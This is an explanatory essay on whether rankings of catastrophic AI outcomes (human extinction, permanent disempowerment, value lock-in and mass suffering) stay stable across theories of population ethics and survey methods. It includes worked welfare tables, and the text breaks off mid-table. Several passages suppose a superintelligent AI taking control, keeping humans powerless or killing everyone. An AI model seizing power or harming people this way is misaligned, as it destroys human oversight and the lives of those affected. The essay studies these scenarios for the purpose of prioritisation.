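# Do rankings of catastrophic AI outcomes hold up across moral frameworks and elicitation methods?

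## The four outcomes and what a stable ranking would be

Four outcomes dominate discussion of the worst that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could bring about. Humanity could die out. Humans could survive but lose all real say in what happens to them. Flawed values could govern the world, with no way to correct them. Or the future could contain suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. People who work on these risks often treat one outcome as worse than another, and they commonly compare the others with extinction. The order influences which dangers researchers study and which ones lawmakers write into statutes, but it might change under a different moral theory or if people were asked in a different way.

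Moral theories differ, among other things, in their axiology, which is their account of what is good or bad in itself and of which outcomes are better than others. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) applies the idea by comparing complete histories of the world that share the same past but differ in whether humans die out by a certain date. An axiology ranks these histories, but it does not by itself settle what anyone ought to do, since other considerations may also matter.

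An elicitation method is how a researcher gets a judgement from a respondent, such as by asking for a rating, a ranking or a probability. The choice of method can matter a good deal. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society, and 62.7% agreed. They then asked a separate sample of 251 Americans to rank eight social issues by importance. Extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

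### The outcomes defined

Human extinction means that no members of the human lineage remain, whether or not other intelligent beings do. A thought experiment in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, imagines that advanced bioweapons give small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone on Earth, so that humanity goes extinct if one group succeeds. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even a disaster that killed billions would not count as extinction. People are scattered across the globe and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction has to explain what would kill the last survivors.

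Sienicki and Sienicki count only living members of *Homo sapiens*. The wider word "lineage" also includes descendant species and uploads (human minds that run on computers). The wider word makes sense because, as Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the evolution of *Homo sapiens* into a new species would not in itself be cause for concern. Greaves also adds the qualifier "premature" because humanity will eventually end whatever anyone does, if only with the heat death of the universe.

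Some cases remain hard to classify. Mogensen imagines a future with no human bodies but billions of minds running on hardware, all derived from scans of people who lived long before. Someone who wants to conserve humanity as it now is may not count its stranger descendants as human, while someone who cares mainly about the values that guide the future may accept even very alien beings, so long as they became alien for the right reasons.

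Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose any real influence over their collective future. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a superintelligent AI takes control, creates a future of almost no value, and keeps *Homo sapiens* alive much as people conserve giant pandas. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a slower route without a takeover, in which people and institutions hand one decision after another to automated systems because the systems perform better. Each step may be reasonable, but together they can weaken the institutions through which humans challenge decisions and change course, until humans have only formal authority. The population could be large and prosperous throughout. The outcome counts as permanent disempowerment only if no realistic means of restoring human influence remains.

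Value lock-in means that one set of values or institutions comes to govern the future and nobody can correct it any longer. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a case in which a country, company or alliance gains military dominance after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. The dominant group writes a constitution and builds an AGI whose goal is to enforce it. Every military and police robot obeys that constitution and prevents attempts to build robots that do not. The regime stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack can destroy it, and periodically reloads the original to check that later systems have not drifted. The regime depends much less on human supporters, whose loyalty can waver. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that leaders with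 loyal automated armies and bureaucracies can rely on a far smaller coalition.

"Nobody can correct it" is slightly too strong here, since the rulers could change their minds but never do. Forethought therefore prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this definition, powerful actors might end up with many different values before lock-in. Afterward, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. "Much smaller" is a matter of degree, so lock-in has no sharp boundary.

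The definition also leaves open whether the surviving values are good or bad, so lock-in has no fixed place in a ranking until someone specifies those values. Forethought observes that a permanently stable dictatorship could be anything from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wanted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the danger more narrowly, as the entrenchment of harmful or outdated values that would cut moral progress short. Outcomes within that narrower range still differ in severity, because a flaw in the values can be slight or monstrous.

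Mass suffering means a future with suffering on a far larger scale than ever before, in humans, animals or digital minds. For example, software minds might be able to feel pain, and their owners might run billions of them as tools because copying them costs almost nothing. Mogensen gives some reasons to take this seriously. Cheap and reliable copying could let digital minds make the future extremely good or extremely bad, and humanity's treatment of animals may be a bad sign for other minds that people regard as tools. Mogensen also grants that some will find this too speculative. In a more familiar scenario from Greaves, an oppressive regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and most future people have very low welfare. This would be mass suffering only if their lives were miserable rather than merely poor.

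### One future, several outcomes

Each definition concerns a different aspect of the future: who is alive, who makes decisions, whether anyone can correct mistakes, or how well lives go. Any single future can be described in all four respects.

| Future | Are humans alive? | Do humans decide? | Can humans correct mistakes? | Is there mass suffering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI conserves humans like pandas | Yes | No | No | Not necessarily |
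| Permanent dictatorship over miserable subjects | Yes | Only the rulers | Only the rulers, who never will | Yes |
| Permanent dictatorship over subjects designed to be content | Yes | Only the rulers | Only the rulers, who never will | No |
| AI kills all humans and builds a civilisation of its own | No | No | No | Depends on the minds it creates |

The second future involves both value lock-in and mass suffering. The third involves lock-in without mass suffering. Forethought thinks this is a more likely form of dictatorship than the dystopias of fiction, because a ruler who can design the population doesn't need to watch or terrorise it. Disempowerment and extinction are the only two outcomes that rule each other out by definition, since disempowerment requires human survivors.

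The term "disempowerment" is also ambiguous when applied to dictatorship. A handful of humans still control the future, so the species has kept its influence while nearly all its members have lost theirs. Sienicki and Sienicki don't specify how influence must be spread among people before humanity counts as having it. They describe a future by three features (biological survival, the capacity to sustain a civilisation, and human agency) and warn that these may not share a scale or add up to a measure of severity. Because welfare is not one of the features, two futures could match on all three and still differ enormously in how much suffering they contain.

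The design of a classification scheme can favour one ranking before anyone has argued for it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, plotted scenarios in which humans lose control of AI by severity and persistence. Their top category covers events that are "maximally severe and permanent", with human extinction as the example. They excluded human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature. That is defensible in a report on emergency preparedness, but it means the scheme can't be used to judge whether disempowerment is better or worse than extinction.

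The broader term "existential catastrophe" raises a similar problem. It refers to an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, so it includes extinction and many futures in which people survive. Greaves considers defining it as anything about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. That definition picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is very bad, which Greaves acknowledges philosophers dispute. Using the term in an argument about the ranking would assume part of the answer.

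### Human extinction and total extinction

During the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), an online debate among people interested in effective altruism, the philosopher William MacAskill warned that the word "extinction" would confuse participants. He distinguished human extinction, as defined above, from total extinction, in which no intelligent life originating on Earth, including AI systems, remains.

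An AI takeover can lead to different outcomes. If the AI kills everyone and goes on to build a civilisation, humans are extinct but total extinction has not occurred. Forethought thinks this would probably follow a takeover that kills humanity. If the AI keeps some humans alive, neither kind of extinction has happened and the outcome is disempowerment. If the AI systems kill everyone and then fail, and no other intelligent life is left, both human extinction and total extinction have happened. A disaster without AI would not necessarily end intelligent life on Earth permanently either. An engineered pandemic would probably spare distantly related animals, and Forethought puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than half, provided most other mammals survive, though this figure is a personal judgement rather than the output of a model.

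The boundary between extinction and survival also depends on whether the survivors must be conscious. Greaves writes of the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". If only a civilisation of intelligent machines that feel nothing remained, that would count as extinction under this wording, but as survival if intelligence were the only requirement. Whether such successors have any value is a separate dispute.

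Debate week participants voted on whether, at the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of "our extinction" or to improve the futures in which "we" survive. MacAskill took the statement to concern total extinction. On that reading, stopping an AI from killing every human being counts mostly as improving the future, because a civilisation of some sort would exist either way. A participant who had human extinction in mind would count the same work as preventing extinction. Two people could therefore cast opposite votes while disagreeing only about the meaning of a word, which is partly why MacAskill proposed a finer division into four activities.

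### Badness, probability and priority

Ranking outcomes by badness means comparing how bad each would be if it occurred, regardless of how likely it is. As Sienicki and Sienicki put it, a low estimated chance of survival is not itself extinction. An outcome's priority, or how much effort it deserves, depends on how bad it is, how likely it is, and how much action can change that likelihood.

An example from Forethought shows that avoiding a much worse outcome can be the lower priority. In the example, terrorists with bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in a degree of authoritarian control that makes the future 5% less valuable at all times. If the future without the lock-in is worth 100 and extinction is worth zero, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Extinction is twenty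 times as bad as the lock-in, but avoiding the lock-in is the better choice because the government would make it certain, while extinction is improbable.

Survey answers diverge in a similar way. In the first American sample that Coleman and colleagues questioned, 68.6% called extinction within the next hundred years a bad outcome. The median respondent put its probability this century at 5% and said it would have to reach 30% before prevention became society's top priority. A majority, 71.4%, named a threshold above their own estimate, which implies that they did not think extinction likely enough for prevention to come first. Yet 62.7% of the same sample had agreed that it should come first, so at least a third of the respondents must have given both answers. A statement about priority is therefore not evidence of how bad someone thinks extinction is.

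### Orders and gaps

An ordinal ranking only orders outcomes from best to worst. A cardinal ranking also specifies how much worse one outcome is than another. In the best-known illustration, Parfit asked readers of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%.

Parfit took for granted that a war that kills 99% of people is worse than peace, and that a war that kills everyone is worse still. Parfit believed most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, so killing the last 1% could prevent nearly all of civilised history. Parfit expected two very different groups to agree: classical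 utilitarians, because of the lost happiness, and people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, because of the lost achievements in science, in art and in progress towards a just world.

A little arithmetic makes the disagreement precise. Write *V* for the value of an outcome and divide the second gap by the first:

*r* = [*V*(99% die) − *V*(100% die)] ÷ [*V*(peace) − *V*(99% die)]

For someone who counts only the people killed, *r* is 1/99, or about 0.01. For someone who also counts future lives, *r* is much larger. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of at least 10<sup>16</sup> future human lives, which he regards as conservative. With eight billion people alive today, and assuming that the survivors of the first war recover and go on to the same long future, *r* is roughly 1.3 million. Both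 calculations put the three outcomes in the same order, but their values of *r* differ by a factor of more than a hundred million. Schubert and colleagues built their experiments on this distinction between order and gap size, asking participants first to rank the outcomes and then to say which gap was larger, with 80% in place of Parfit's 99%.

### How a ranking can fail

The most obvious failure is a reversal, in which two outcomes swap places when the theory or the question changes. For example, a permanent regime might leave most people wretched and a minority very happy, with slightly more happiness than misery overall. A theory of value that adds up welfare ranks this regime above total extinction, but one that gives suffering much greater weight than happiness can rank it below. This is a true reversal only if both rankings are of the same outcomes. If one person pictures an empty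 planet and another pictures a thriving machine civilisation, their rankings of "extinction" may differ even if their values don't conflict.

A ranking can also keep its order while the gaps grow or shrink, as in Parfit's case, and this can reverse a decision. If the world government in the earlier example reduced the value of the future by 0.5% instead of 5%, extinction would still be the worse outcome and its probability would still be 1%. But the expected value would now be 99.5 with the government and 99 without it, which reverses the recommendation. Choosing between risks therefore requires some agreement about the size of the gaps, because agreement about order is often not enough.

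The last possibility is that two outcomes have no order. For example, AI might keep humans comfortable but powerless in one future, while in another humans govern themselves badly, under harsh institutions they can never reform. The first is better for welfare and the second for self-rule. Someone might judge that neither is better overall, yet deny that they are equally good. One test is to make the people in the first future slightly more comfortable. If the two futures had been equal, the first would now be better. If the person still judges that neither is better, the outcomes are incomparable by that person's standards. This differs from ordinary uncertainty, in which an order exists but the person does not know it. Standard surveys are bad at detecting incomparability because respondents asked to rank outcomes from best to worst will do so even if they think no ranking exists, unless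 the form lets them say so.

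## What theories of population ethics say about the order

The four outcomes differ enormously in how many people ever live and in how well their lives go. Extinction leaves no future people, while a locked-in regime could govern trillions. Ranking these outcomes requires a view about the value of an extra person's existence. Theories that provide one, called population axiologies, rank outcomes that differ in how many people, or which people, ever live.

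Most of these theories represent each life by a single number, its lifetime welfare, which measures how good the life is for the person living it. Lives above zero are worth living and lives below zero are not. Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that people can use such a theory without believing that welfare is the only good, because they can use it just to compare outcomes that are alike in every other respect. Goods such as self-rule therefore need separate treatment. In the formulas below, *w* is one person's lifetime welfare, *N* is the number of people who ever live, and Σ is a sum over all of them, including the long dead.

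### The total view

On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare:

*V* = Σ *w*

Each extra life at a given level adds the same value, however many people there already are. If most future lives would be good, extinction is therefore extremely bad, and Mogensen notes that the deaths of everyone now living would be only a very small part of the loss. As an illustration, Greaves (2016) said in a Cambridge talk, *Extinction risk and population ethics*, that the lost lives might be worth 100,000 times as much as making every life 10% better for a century.

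This depends on future lives being good on balance, because misery lowers the total. It also depends on how human survival affects wild animals. Populations of land vertebrate species have declined by an average of 28% over about forty years, and Mogensen considers the possibility that human survival displaces a far larger number of wild animals. If their lives are barely worth living but there are enough of them, the total view could rank a world without humans higher. Mogensen does not claim that there are enough, and mentions an opposite possibility, that only human technology could protect life on Earth from the brightening Sun in about a billion years.

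That comparison resembles the best-known objection to the total view, which Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. The total view implies that for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a better one in which nobody's life is more than barely worth living. A hundred people at welfare 10 have a total of 1,000 and two hundred thousand people at 0.01 have a total of 2,000, so the total view ranks the second population higher.

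Some philosophers accept the conclusion and try to explain away its repugnance. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, lists several possible sources of error in the intuition against it. People have little intuitive grasp of very large numbers, or of how small amounts add up. They may also picture a life "barely worth living" as a bad life, although by definition the person living it has reason to be glad of it.

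Another reply changes how welfare is measured. Teruji Thomas and Jacob Nebel have each explored versions of the total view in which a life has two scores, one for higher goods and one for lower pleasures. These views rank populations by their total of higher goods and use the total of lower pleasures only to break ties. No number of lives with nothing but mild pleasures can then outweigh a population with higher goods. Mogensen points out that, similarly, if some lives are rich in higher goods, no number of lives that are slightly bad on the lower scale can make the population worse than nothing. Whether a future of mass suffering is worse than extinction would then depend on the kind of suffering as well as the amount.

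### The average view

The average view ranks outcomes by average welfare over all lives ever lived:

*V* = Σ *w* ÷ *N*

The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, since adding people cannot make up for a fall in the average. But it leads to what Gustaf Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose a hundred people live at welfare 10. Adding one person at −10 reduces the average to about 9.8, while adding a hundred people at 5 reduces it to 7.5. The average view therefore ranks adding one miserable person above adding a hundred people whose lives are worth living.

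*Population Ethics* argues that the average view does not deserve the word "sadistic", because the result arises from counting a good life below the average against an outcome, not from counting misery in its favour. That defence does not help with Parfit's Hell Three case, in which most people have lives much worse than nothing and their children would suffer slightly less. Having the children would raise the average, so the average view implies that it would make the world better.

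Most population ethicists find that verdict extremely implausible, but other people may not. Mogensen reports a study with Caviola and others in which people without philosophical training compared concrete populations. They tended to judge it good to add people with negative welfare if this raised the average. When the researchers asked the question in the abstract, participants leaned mildly the other way, with a mean rating of 3.31 on a scale where 1 meant very bad and 4 meant neither good nor bad.

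Greaves raised another difficulty in the Cambridge talk. Since the average covers everyone who has ever lived, whether it is good to have a child today depends partly on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which seems irrelevant. Averaging only over people alive now or later would avoid this problem, but the value of an outcome would then depend on when someone evaluates it.

Variable value theories are a compromise between the total and average views. They multiply average welfare by a function of population size that rises steeply at first and then levels off, so an extra good life adds much more value when there are ten people than when there are a hundred billion, when it adds very little. With large populations, these theories come close to the average view and share its problems.

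### Critical levels and ranges

A critical-level view subtracts a fixed positive amount, *c*, from the welfare of each life before adding:

*V* = Σ (*w* − *c*)

An added life improves the world only if its welfare is above *c*. Thornley, in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, gives an example in which the choice of *c* decides the order. One population has one person with welfare 5, and the other has three people with welfare 2 each. If *c* is 0, the populations score 5 and 6, so the larger one is better. If *c* is 4, they score 1 and −6, so the smaller one is better.

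Critical-level views also imply a version of the Sadistic Conclusion. If *c* is 3, a life at −10 contributes −13, while fourteen lives at +2 contribute −14, so adding one miserable person is better than adding fourteen people who are glad to be alive. Greaves describes the choice of critical level as a dilemma. A low level permits something close to the Repugnant Conclusion, because a huge population with lives just above that level can be better than any population with excellent lives. A high level avoids this, but it makes adding many more worthwhile lives count as bad.

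The critical level matters for futures with digital minds. Mogensen discusses a scenario by the economist Robin Hanson in which copies of human minds do most of the work. Many of the copies exist only for the minutes or hours it takes to finish one task. Even if their brief lives are pleasant, their lifetime welfare is tiny and probably falls below any critical level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. A vast economy of such minds could therefore be very good on the total view but a moral catastrophe on a critical-level view.

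One response to the dilemma is to replace the single level with a range. One population is then at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high at every level in the range. If their order changes from one level to another, the two are incomparable. Thornley's populations, for example, are incomparable when the range is 0 to 4. A range from zero to the level where lives become clearly good avoids both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions.

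But incomparability can spread to cases that involve severe losses. Thornley starts with one person at 20, then lowers that person's welfare to 19 and adds someone at 2. The score falls from 16 to 13 at level 4 but rises from 20 to 21 at level 0. Because it doesn't fall at every level in the range, the change is not for the worse. Repeating the step eventually leaves the original person in agony among many people with mediocre lives, and this population is still not worse than the first. John Broome calls this "greedy" neutrality, because lives that are supposed to be neutral can cancel any loss. Some defenders of critical ranges accept this result. Thornley prefers to place the imprecision in how much of a given good it takes to outweigh a given bad.

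### The procreation asymmetry

Many people believe that it is wrong to create someone who will be miserable but that there is no comparable reason to create someone who will be happy. As a claim about outcomes, the procreation asymmetry holds that an added miserable life makes things worse and an added happy life does not make them better. The simplest formula counts everyone who exists whatever happens in full, and everyone else only if their welfare is negative:

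*V* = Σ *w* (people who exist in every outcome) + Σ min(*w*, 0) (everyone else)

Here min(*w*, 0) is the person's welfare if it is below zero, and zero otherwise.

Nils Holtug argued that the asymmetry favours extinction. Some of the billions of future people would surely be miserable. The asymmetry counts their misery against creating them but gives no weight to the happiness of the rest, so it would be better to let humanity end. *Population Ethics* gives a similar case, in which almost everyone in a world has an excellent life but a few have a rare disease that makes life not worth living. The simple asymmetry ranks an empty world above this one.

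Mogensen replies that the argument assumes that something bad plus something neutral must add up to something bad. Defenders of the asymmetry have reason to deny this. Consider three possible worlds, where a dash means that the person never exists:

| World | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | – | – |
| Q | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 5 | −1 | 5 |

R seems better than Q because the same people exist in both, and Carla gains more than Ben loses. The asymmetry also implies that P is not better than Q, because Q only adds two lives worth living. If P were better than R, which is better than Q, then P would also be better than Q. The asymmetry rules that out, so P is not better than R, even though R adds a miserable life. By the same reasoning, a future with some miserable people is not automatically worse than extinction.

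This reply requires "neutral" to mean "incomparable" rather than "equally good". If adding Carla at 1 and adding her at 5 were each exactly as good as not adding her, they would be as good as each other, which is absurd. But if neutral means incomparable, added lives can cancel good things as well as bad ones. Mogensen concludes that someone who accepts the asymmetry will struggle to show that human survival is better than extinction, even if every future life would be well worth living. In the Cambridge talk, Greaves goes further and claims that nobody has made a view of this general kind precise without accepting some absurdity.

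Milder views give suffering extra weight without ignoring happiness. Prioritarianism, for example, holds that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off the person is. Mogensen shows that adding a life with welfare −10 therefore does more harm than adding a life with welfare +10 does good. On such a view, the future looks worse than on the total view, but enough happiness can still outweigh some misery.

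### Negative utilitarianism

Negative utilitarianism goes further and leaves happiness out of the calculation altogether. It separates the good and bad parts of each life and counts only the bad part, *s*:

*V* = −Σ *s*

Negative utilitarianism implies that every new life makes the world worse, because even a wonderful life contains some suffering. R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that the theory would approve of a weapon that killed all humans instantly and painlessly, since each of them would have suffered at least a little had they lived.

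Following the philosopher Simon Knutsson, Mogensen points out that killing all humans would minimise human suffering, but other animals would go on suffering, and their suffering might increase. The argument leads more directly to the conclusion that it would be best if no being capable of suffering existed. This matters for a ranking of AI outcomes because human extinction would not end suffering if other sentient beings remained. The correction does little to make the theory more attractive, and Mogensen reports that few contemporary philosophers take the theory seriously. Karl Popper's remarks inspired it, but he later rejected this reading of them. The asymmetry and prioritarianism retain the theory's underlying idea that suffering calls for a response in a way that the mere absence of pleasure does not.

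### Why every theory has a cost

An argument from Parfit shows why we are unlikely to find a theory that avoids the objections above. It starts with a hundred people at welfare 10. Adding another hundred people at 6, without affecting anyone else, does not seem to make things worse, since the new lives are well worth living. Moving all two hundred people to 9 then seems to be an improvement, since total welfare rises from 1,600 to 1,800 and the inequality disappears. It follows that two hundred people at 9 are better than a hundred people at 10. Repeating the two steps many times leads to an immense population of lives barely worth living.

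Anyone who wants to avoid that result has to reject one of the steps, or deny that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next. Impossibility theorems generalise the problem by proving that no population axiology can meet all of several conditions that each seem compelling, such as avoiding the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions and never preferring an unequal population to an equal one with more welfare. Greaves describes choosing a theory as choosing which intuition to give up. Every theorem known when Greaves wrote the survey assumes that the Repugnant Conclusion or a close relative is false, so accepting these conclusions avoids all of those theorems. This is an argument for the total view, but someone who finds the Repugnant Conclusion harder to believe than any of the other conditions can reasonably reject that argument.

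The theorems show that every theory has serious drawbacks, but they don't show that all theories are equally good. Careful people are therefore likely to keep disagreeing about the order of the four outcomes, which is why Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, study how to act when one gives some credence to several theories.

### A worked example

All figures in this example are invented and are not forecasts. Suppose there are 100 billion past and present lives, each with welfare +3. Extinction cuts short 8 billion of them, reducing their welfare to +1.5, and nobody of any kind comes afterwards. In every other outcome, the 8 billion live out their lives. The last column gives the amount of suffering in each outcome, for the negative utilitarian ranking.

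| Outcome | Future lives | Suffering in each future life |
|---|---|---|
| Good future | 1,000 billion at +10 | 1 |
| Comfortable disempowerment | 100 billion at +8 | 1 |
| Lock-in | 1,000 billion at +2 | 4 |
| Limited mass suffering | 950 billion at +5 and 50 billion at −30 | 2 for lives at +5, 35 for lives at −30 |
| Severe mass suffering | 800 billion at +5 and 200 billion at −30 | 2 for lives at +5, 35 for lives at −30 |
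| Extinction | None | None, but 1 extra unit for each of the 8 billion killed |

The next table gives the scores, with each outcome's rank in brackets. The average column shows average welfare across all lives. The other columns show the change, in billions of units, from a world where the 100 billion live out their lives and nobody follows them. The critical level is 3.

| Outcome | Total | Average | Critical level | Asymmetry | Negative utilitarianism |
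|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | +10,000 (1) | 9.36 (1) | +7,000 (1) | 0 (1=) | −1,000 (3) |
| Comfortable disempowerment | +800 (4) | 5.5 (2) | +500 (2) | 0 (1=) | −100 (2) |
| Lock-in | +2,000 (3) | 2.09 (5) | −1,000 (5) | 0 (1=) | −4,000 (5) |
| Limited mass suffering | +3,250 (2) | 3.23 (3) | +250 (3) | −1,500 (5) | −3,650 (4) |
| Severe mass suffering | −2,000 (6) | −1.55 (6) | −5,000 (6) | −6,000 (6) | −8,600 (6) |
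| Extinction | −12 (5) | 2.88 (4) | −12 (4) | −12 (4) | −8 (1) |

Lock-in illustrates how the scores are calculated. On the total view, 1,000 billion lives at +2 add 2,000. The average view divides total welfare of 2,300 by 1,100 billion lives, which gives 2.09. At a critical level of 3, each life counts as −1, so the total is −1,000. The asymmetry gives zero because nobody is miserable. The asymmetry column uses the simple formula, which adds bad lives and neutral lives together. On the version Mogensen defends, many of these comparisons would have no answer.

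The clearest reversal is between lock-in and extinction. Lock-in is better than extinction on the total view and under the asymmetry, but worse on the average view, the critical-level view and negative utilitarianism. People under the regime have lives worth living, but worse lives than people have had so far. The total view and the critical-level view disagree about whether it is good that these people exist.

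Limited mass suffering includes 50 billion people with terrible lives, about six times as many as are alive today. It still ranks above extinction on the total, average and critical-level views, because its 950 billion good lives outweigh the terrible ones. It also ranks above lock-in on these views, even though nobody in lock-in is miserable. Under the asymmetry, the good lives add no value, so limited mass suffering ranks below extinction.

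Severe mass suffering comes last under all five theories, and no other outcome has the same position in every column. Under negative utilitarianism, extinction comes first, and the good future ranks below comfortable disempowerment only because it has ten times as many people, each of whom suffers a little.

Theories of population ethics differ on the size of the gaps between outcomes as well as on their order. On the total view, the gap in value between the good future and extinction is about five times the gap between extinction and severe mass suffering. On the average view, it is about 1.5 times. This difference could change whether extinction or severe mass suffering is the risk that deserves priority.

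### Which results depend on the figures

If the people under the locked-in regime live at +4 instead of +2, lock-in scores +4,000 on the total view, 3.91 on the average view and +1,000 on the critical-level view. It then ranks above extinction on all three, so the order no longer reverses between them. In this example, lock-in ranks below extinction on the average view only if welfare under the regime is below about +2.87, and on the critical-level view only if it is below about +2.99.

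The ranking also depends on the critical level. With lives at +2, a critical level of 1 would give lock-in a score of +1,000 and put it well above extinction. Defenders of critical-level views disagree about where the level lies, so there is no single critical-level ranking of a mediocre but permanent regime.

The total view ranks comfortable disempowerment low because its population is small. If an AI kept 1,000 billion people at +8 instead of 100 billion, the score would rise from +800 to +8,000, second only to the good future. Severe mass suffering could also move up from last place. If its 800 billion happier people lived at +8, its total would be +400, and the total view would rank it above extinction despite 200 billion lives of misery.

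Other results barely depend on the figures. Under the simple asymmetry, 400 million lives at −30 offset the 12 billion units of welfare that living people lose through extinction. Any future with more misery than that ranks below extinction, however many happy people it contains. In a population of 1,000 billion, 400 million is one person in 2,500. Negative utilitarianism ranks extinction as the least bad outcome on almost any assumptions about these futures, because the suffering in a large population is bound to exceed the suffering involved in killing 8 billion people quickly.

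A range of views between the total view and the asymmetry give suffering extra weight. In limited mass suffering, the happy lives add 4,750 and the miserable ones subtract 1,500. Someone who multiplies the weight of negative welfare by 3 still ranks this future above extinction, but someone who multiplies it by 3.2 ranks it below. People can thus disagree about whether this future is worse than extinction because of a fairly small difference in how much weight they give suffering.

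### Lives that no choice affects

The average and critical-level columns have the same order. The reason is that the 100 billion past and present lives have an average welfare of 3, which is also the critical level. For every outcome in the table:

average − 3 = critical-level score ÷ number of people who ever live

For the good future this is 7,000 ÷ 1,100, or 6.36, which gives an average of 9.36. An outcome raises the average above 3 exactly when its critical-level score is positive. The relative sizes of the gains can still differ between the two views, because the divisor changes with the population. The good future's gain is 14 times that of comfortable disempowerment on the critical-level view, but about 2.5 times on the average view.

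If a million billion other lives at +3 also exist whatever happens on Earth, perhaps on distant planets, the divisor is almost the same for every outcome. The average view then also makes the good future about 14 times as large an improvement. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove this in general in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. They call a theory additive if each life contributes a fixed amount to the value of the world, regardless of who else exists. The average view is not additive, but as the unaffected background population grows, its evaluations approach those of a critical-level view whose level is the average welfare of that population. Variable value theories behave the same way, and several egalitarian theories approach prioritarianism.

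The real background may be very large. In an earlier version of the same paper, Tarsney and Thomas (2022) count only mammals. They assume that 100 billion have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs went extinct and that a tenth of them are replaced each year, which gives about 6.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> past lives. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup>. Most of these animals had short lives, so their average lifetime welfare is probably close to zero.

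This would change the worked example. If the average includes 6.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> animals at welfare zero, the average view behaves like a critical-level view with its level at zero, which is the total view. Lock-in then ranks above extinction. About 44 billion such animals would be enough to reverse the order. In the average column, lock-in therefore ranks below extinction only if the average excludes animals.

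Tarsney and Thomas also calculate how the background population affects the priority of preventing a catastrophe that would eliminate the future population. In their illustration, society could either raise the welfare of 10 billion people now alive from 1 to 1.5 or reduce the chance of the catastrophe, which starts at 50%. The future population would be 10<sup>17</sup> people at welfare 2. With no background population, prevention takes priority on the average view only if it reduces the risk by at least 25 percentage points. With 10<sup>13</sup> background lives at welfare zero, a reduction of about one in 8,000 is enough. With 10<sup>20</sup>, the threshold is one in 40 million, almost exactly the same as on the corresponding critical-level view.

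A defender of the average view could avoid these results by ignoring everyone whom present choices cannot affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the idea of making the world as a whole better. This restriction can also lead two people with the same values and information to work against each other, because they act at different times and so count different populations. A defender could instead give animals less weight. But even when Tarsney and Thomas count only mammals and scale them down by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, using mice as the standard, they estimate a background population of about 2.3 × 10<sup>13</sup>, more than a thousand times the present human population.

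Convergence makes the average view more sensitive to the number of future people, but it does not guarantee that more people are better. If most wild animals suffer more than they enjoy, the effective critical level is negative. If it were −3, adding the people in the severe mass suffering future, whose average welfare is −2, would raise the average. The average view would then rank that future above extinction, which is the same problem as in Hell Three. The background population could instead consist mostly of advanced civilisations elsewhere in the universe, whose welfare might be very high or very low. Extinction's rank on the average view would then depend on the welfare of civilisations that nobody on Earth can ever reach.

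## What rights, self-rule and loyalty to humanity add to the order

The formulas for ranking populations have no term for power, rights or achievement. Four of the five put comfortable disempowerment above extinction in the worked example, based only on how many people lived and how well. Someone who also cares whether people govern themselves, what they achieve or whether humanity continues may order the outcomes differently, even if every welfare score stays the same.

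### Bad outcomes and wrong acts

Which outcome is worst and which would be most wrong to bring about are separate questions, and some moral theories cover only one of them. If an asteroid killed everyone, the loss could be as great as in a deliberate massacre, but nobody would have done wrong. It can also be seriously wrong for a faction to seize power by force, even if it then governs wisely and things turn out well.

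An AI outcome can be much worse, or much less bad, than the wrongdoing behind it would suggest. Humanity could gradually lose control of its future without anyone having acted very wrongly. But a small group that used AI to take over the world would have committed an enormous wrong, even if its rule were mild and eventually collapsed.

Views on the ethics of human extinction fall into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. On further-loss views, the absence of humans afterwards is also bad, for instance because of the happiness, art and science that will never exist. Pro-extinctionists think this absence would be better than humanity's continued existence, usually because of how much suffering life contains or how much damage humans do to nature. Nearly all of them still condemn killing people to bring about extinction.

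These views give different verdicts on three ways a superintelligent AI could end humanity:

| What the AI does | Equivalence views | Further-loss views | Pro-extinctionist views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone violently | Very bad | Very bad, often mainly because of the lost future | The killing is very bad, but the absence of humans is an improvement |
| Kills everyone instantly and painlessly | Bad if death harms the person who dies | Very bad | The killing is usually wrong, but the absence of humans is an improvement |
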